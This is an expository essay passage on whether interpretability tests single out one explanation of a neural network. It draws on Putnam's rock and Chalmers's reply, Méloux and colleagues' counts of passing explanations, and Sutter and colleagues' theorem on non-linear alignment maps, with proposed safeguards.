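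Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's construction and replies to it. The construction compares a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, with a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states in the seven successive minutes, s₁ to s₇, are all different. If A is defined as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. Someone could claim in the same way that the rock can add, by writing out seven additions with their answers and assigning one to each minute.

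Chalmers objects that this map covers only a single run. To really implement the machine, the rock must also be such that it would have followed the machine's rules if it had been in a different state or received a different input. Putnam's construction gives no reason to expect that.

But Chalmers shows that this requirement isn't enough. If a system keeps a record of every input it has received, and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, then it implements every finite automaton with the same input-output behaviour. The record is different for every history of inputs, so the map can assign each history to whatever state the automaton would have been in. For example, such a system that always outputs 0 would count as running a program that works out whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

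Chalmers therefore considers automata whose states have several parts, and requires each part to correspond to a separate physical region. Similarly, the benchmark by Méloux and colleagues doesn't allow a wire to belong to two variables. Chalmers concedes that a false implementation could still pass if every region recorded the whole previous state of every other region. But with three regions, such a system would triple in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, which is too large to build.

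In a post on the forum LessWrong, Petroncini makes a simpler objection to Putnam's rock example. A processor's map from voltages to bits is fixed before anyone runs a program on it, whereas the map for the rock has to be made afterwards by someone who already knows what the computation should have been.

Even when a map is fixed in advance, a different map may also fit. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a gate with three levels of output. It gives 5 to 10 V if both inputs are above 5 V, less than 2.5 V if both are below 2.5 V, and something in between otherwise. It is an AND gate if everything above 5 V counts as a 1, and an OR gate if everything above 2.5 V does. Another of Shagrir's devices is an AND gate under both thresholds. When all its wires are at 3 V, two 0s give a 0 under the 5 V threshold, and two 1s give a 1 under the 2.5 V threshold. The two-bit adder's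 voltages can similarly represent two different sums.

Shagrir grants that very few systems implement any given complex automaton, and that a description of the gate with all three levels implies both the AND and the OR. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata. So they agree that more than one description of a system can be correct, but that not every description is. How many explanations pass in practice depends on the system and the test.

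### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass for small neural networks. Its main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

One search first tested every possible subnetwork on its own, with everything else removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR without a mistake. The search then looked for ways to label each neuron in these subnetworks with a logic gate that fitted its activity. Each subnetwork had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which made 45,543 explanations in all.

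The other search began with an algorithm. XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both", as "a without b, or b without a", or in many longer ways. They listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of limited depth might follow. For this example they tried two, looking for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 ways to assign these values to neurons, and both formulas passed.

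These totals exclude explanations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, so the ambiguity seen in the half-adder doesn't explain their size. Some of the variety comes from the choice of threshold. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the inputs are 1. A researcher who sets the threshold at 0.5 will call the neuron an OR gate, and one who sets it at 1.5 will call it an AND gate, as with Shagrir's device. Either label can pass if the later neurons are labelled to match.

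Larger networks had more explanations:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number found, starting from parts | Median number found, starting from algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. The figures for the search from parts are too low because that search covered only subnetworks that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way to locate an algorithm, and none had exactly one explanation in the search from parts.

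Training networks to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of passing explanations, up to four gates, with no significant change after that. This is mildly encouraging for research on large models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

Some of these explanations may not really conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or put the same algorithm in different places. By that definition, the half-adder has two incompatible explanations of its sum:

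- sum = (a OR b) AND n1
- sum = (NOT n2) OR (NOT n3)

Both explanations follow from the same wiring diagram and correctly predict what happens when someone fixes the values of the wires they mention. They leave out different wires, but neither is wrong. Some of the 45,543 explanations may also be partial views of one mechanism, though it is unclear how many.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, and that preferring the simplest one doesn't solve the problem. It would be odd to reject an entirely different account because it needs one more neuron. They suggest that researchers could either give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the network, or adopt stricter tests, such as requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out. The faithfulness test in the later benchmark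 is based on that requirement. They add that there may never be a test that singles out one explanation, and compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities and make the same predictions.

They acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

### A theorem about searched maps

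In those experiments, each variable had to sit in its own set of neurons. Many researchers drop this restriction, because networks often spread a variable over neurons that also do other work. Distributed alignment search, the method that did best on Llama-3.1's additions, first recodes a layer's activity into an equal number of new coordinates and then swaps some of those. In symbols, with φ for the recoding, which has to be reversible:

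new state = φ⁻¹(variable's coordinates from φ(source), all other coordinates from φ(base))

The recoding φ is called an alignment map. Researchers train it to make the swaps succeed. They usually allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the coordinates, but the definition of a valid abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function.

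They prove that under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a network's task has an alignment map under which it passes every interchange intervention on that network. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same state.
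3. From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. For states that arise without a swap in that layer, it uses a recoding in which each coordinate alone identifies the entire state. This is possible because a coordinate can be any real number, and there are far more real numbers than states. Any coordinate the proof assigns to a variable is therefore enough to determine that variable's value.

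A swap then combines coordinates from different runs, typically producing a combination that no ordinary run could. The coordinates still identify the runs they came from, so they determine what the algorithm would output. By the third assumption, infinitely many unused network states lead to that output. The proof defines φ⁻¹ to map the combination to one of these states.

Suppose a network adds two-bit numbers and meets the assumptions. The base is 1 + 0, and the source is 1 + 1. After the swap, the "carry" coordinate identifies 1 + 1, and the rest identify 1 + 0. Under the correct model of the adder, the answer should now be 3, so someone defending that model builds a map that sends this combination to a state with output 3. Under the shortcut model, where nothing depends on the carry, the answer should still be 1, so its defender maps the same combination to a state with output 1. Both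 models pass every swap, regardless of how the network actually adds.

The map works like a table of answers. This is close to Chalmers's device with a record of its inputs, which counts as running any program with the right input-output behaviour because different input histories always leave different records. The proof also resembles his ever-growing system, in which every part stores the state of all the others. That system becomes impossibly large, but a real number can hold any amount of information in its digits. Numbers in a computer have limited precision, so the theorem describes an idealised network. Experiments are needed to show whether anyone could find such maps for real networks.

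### Good scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as a non-linear alignment map and trained it to make swaps succeed. They compared it with linear maps and with maps that assign whole neurons to variables.

A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned the pair-matching task that Geiger and colleagues had built into a network by hand. With linear maps, the hand-built network's procedure had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher might have concluded that the third layer no longer held the information. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

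They then repeated the test on networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so there was no method to discover, but the most complex maps still reached an IIA of more than 80%. The task has only two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%.

The results were more extreme for Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences like the one about John's apple with the right name, and the algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. The four models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, untrained models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%.

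These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because nearly every scored run contains a swap, and the map affects what a swap does. Even if the network's own answer is wrong, a well-trained map can steer the swapped state towards the right answer.

Another experiment comes closest to testing IIA against an answer key. Here a network receives three pairs of items. Let p, q and r record whether the items in each pair match. The network's task is to compute (p AND q) OR (q AND r), which always equals q AND (p OR r). The two formulas have different intermediate variables, and Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow each, using a version of Interchange Intervention Training. They then tested both formulas on both networks:

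| Formula the network learned to follow | Right formula, linear map | Wrong formula, linear map | Wrong formula, non-linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (p AND q) OR (q AND r) | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| q AND (p OR r) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

On the same networks, IIA distinguished the right explanation from the wrong one with linear maps but not with non-linear maps. The comparison somewhat favours linear maps, because training forced each variable into its own set of neurons, where it is easy to recover with a linear map.

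Sutter and colleagues caution that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In the matching task, their non-linear maps also failed to support an algorithm that stores the first item, with an IIA of around 50%. Further tests suggested that the network did contain this information but that the maps were too small to use it.

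The 100% result for untrained language models has a similar limit. The test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly.

### Why the adders hide the problem

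None of this can happen in the benchmark, because Méloux and colleagues built every map by hand. They decided which wire holds the internal carry before they calculated any score, so no search could adapt the map to a wrong explanation. They knew about the danger, since their 2026 paper cites both the identifiability study and the theorem as evidence that existing measures accept false explanations, and Tiago Pimentel co-authored both the benchmark and the theorem.

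Fixing the maps keeps the benchmark sound, but its results are then only weak evidence about how measures perform with a searched map. Replacing IIA with CAE would not automatically help, because the theorem applies to the consistency condition that CAE estimates. The theorem covers only states that inputs and swaps can produce, though, and CAE can also sample other states. The benchmark doesn't test whether sampling those states would expose a bad map found by search.

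The two-bit adder loses information about its input, so it would be a poor place to look for the problem even if someone did search for the map. The right-hand column receives a₀, b₀ and the carry-in, and passes on only a sum digit and the internal carry. Together with a₁ and b₁, which the circuit hasn't used yet, these make four bits, down from five, so the 32 possible inputs lead to only 16 states. For example, 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 lead to the same state. This loss violates the theorem's second assumption and makes some false explanations fail under every possible map. If someone claimed that the circuit still stores a₀ at this point, no recoding of the four bits could make the claim true.

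The adder also has no spare states if its wires can only be 0 or 1. All 16 states occur in ordinary additions, whereas the proof requires infinitely many unused ones. The lack of spare states rules out the shortcut model, even if we allow any reversible recoding of the four bits. Only one of the 16 states leads to the answer 0. Starting from that state, swapping a different value into the supposed carry variable must produce another state, and so a different answer. But the carry affects nothing in the shortcut model, so the answer should still be 0.

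Neural networks don't have these protections, because their signals vary continuously and leave plenty of states unused. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, apart from rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps every input distinct in every layer. A measure can therefore reject every wrong explanation of an adder and still accept a wrong explanation of a network when a search can choose the map.

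### Restricting the map

The strictest remedy, proposed by Chalmers, is to give each variable its own group of parts. Such a map can't mix information from the whole layer into every variable. But in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, maps of this kind generally gave the lowest IIA, even on trained networks. The requirement may also rule out true explanations of networks that store variables in overlapping sets of neurons. Chalmers has a similar worry, because a computer with virtual memory still runs its program even though it moves its data around and a variable may have no fixed location. Separate groups don't guarantee a unique explanation either, since all 159 ways to locate an algorithm in the XOR network used them.

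Allowing only linear maps is a common compromise. It worked well on the two networks whose formulas were known, and in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose along with the model's ability to do the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which that assumption seems to fail, including one on how recurrent networks store sequences. When it fails, a linear search can miss a variable that is present. Linear maps can also overfit. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves.

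Researchers could instead allow any map but penalise complicated ones. For the adder's internal carry there are 1,024 possible swaps, each with an answer from 0 to 7. A map that stored all the answers would need 3,072 bits, while picking out one of the fifteen wires takes four, so a penalty would easily reject the stored answers. Less extreme cases are harder, because nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain of, say, five percentage points in IIA is worth. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's internal state. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed several ways to measure this trade-off, but Sutter and colleagues write that the debate was never settled.

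Reporting how IIA changes with the complexity of the map would be more useful than giving one score. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, which the eight-layer score alone would not have shown.

Testing on unseen inputs is probably the easiest safeguard, and it matters as much to people who care only about prediction and control as to people who want the truth. An explanation that works only for names in the training set is of little use to either group. The new inputs have to differ in the right way, though, because an explanation of the untrained Pythia model still passed on new sentences with familiar names. Even new inputs may not be enough to reject a wrong algorithm. In the experiment with three pairs, the wrong formula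 passed even though the items were random lists of numbers and the test inputs were therefore almost certainly all new.

An untrained network is a useful control because it shows how high a map can score when the network has learned nothing. If a map reaches 80% on random weights, then 85% on the trained network is weak evidence for an explanation. But like a test on unseen inputs, this control can miss a wrong algorithm. A trained network contains information that an untrained one lacks, and a flexible map can use it to support the wrong algorithm as well as the right one. To check for that, researchers need to run the same search with a deliberately wrong algorithm on a network whose method they know, as Sutter and colleagues did with the two formulas.
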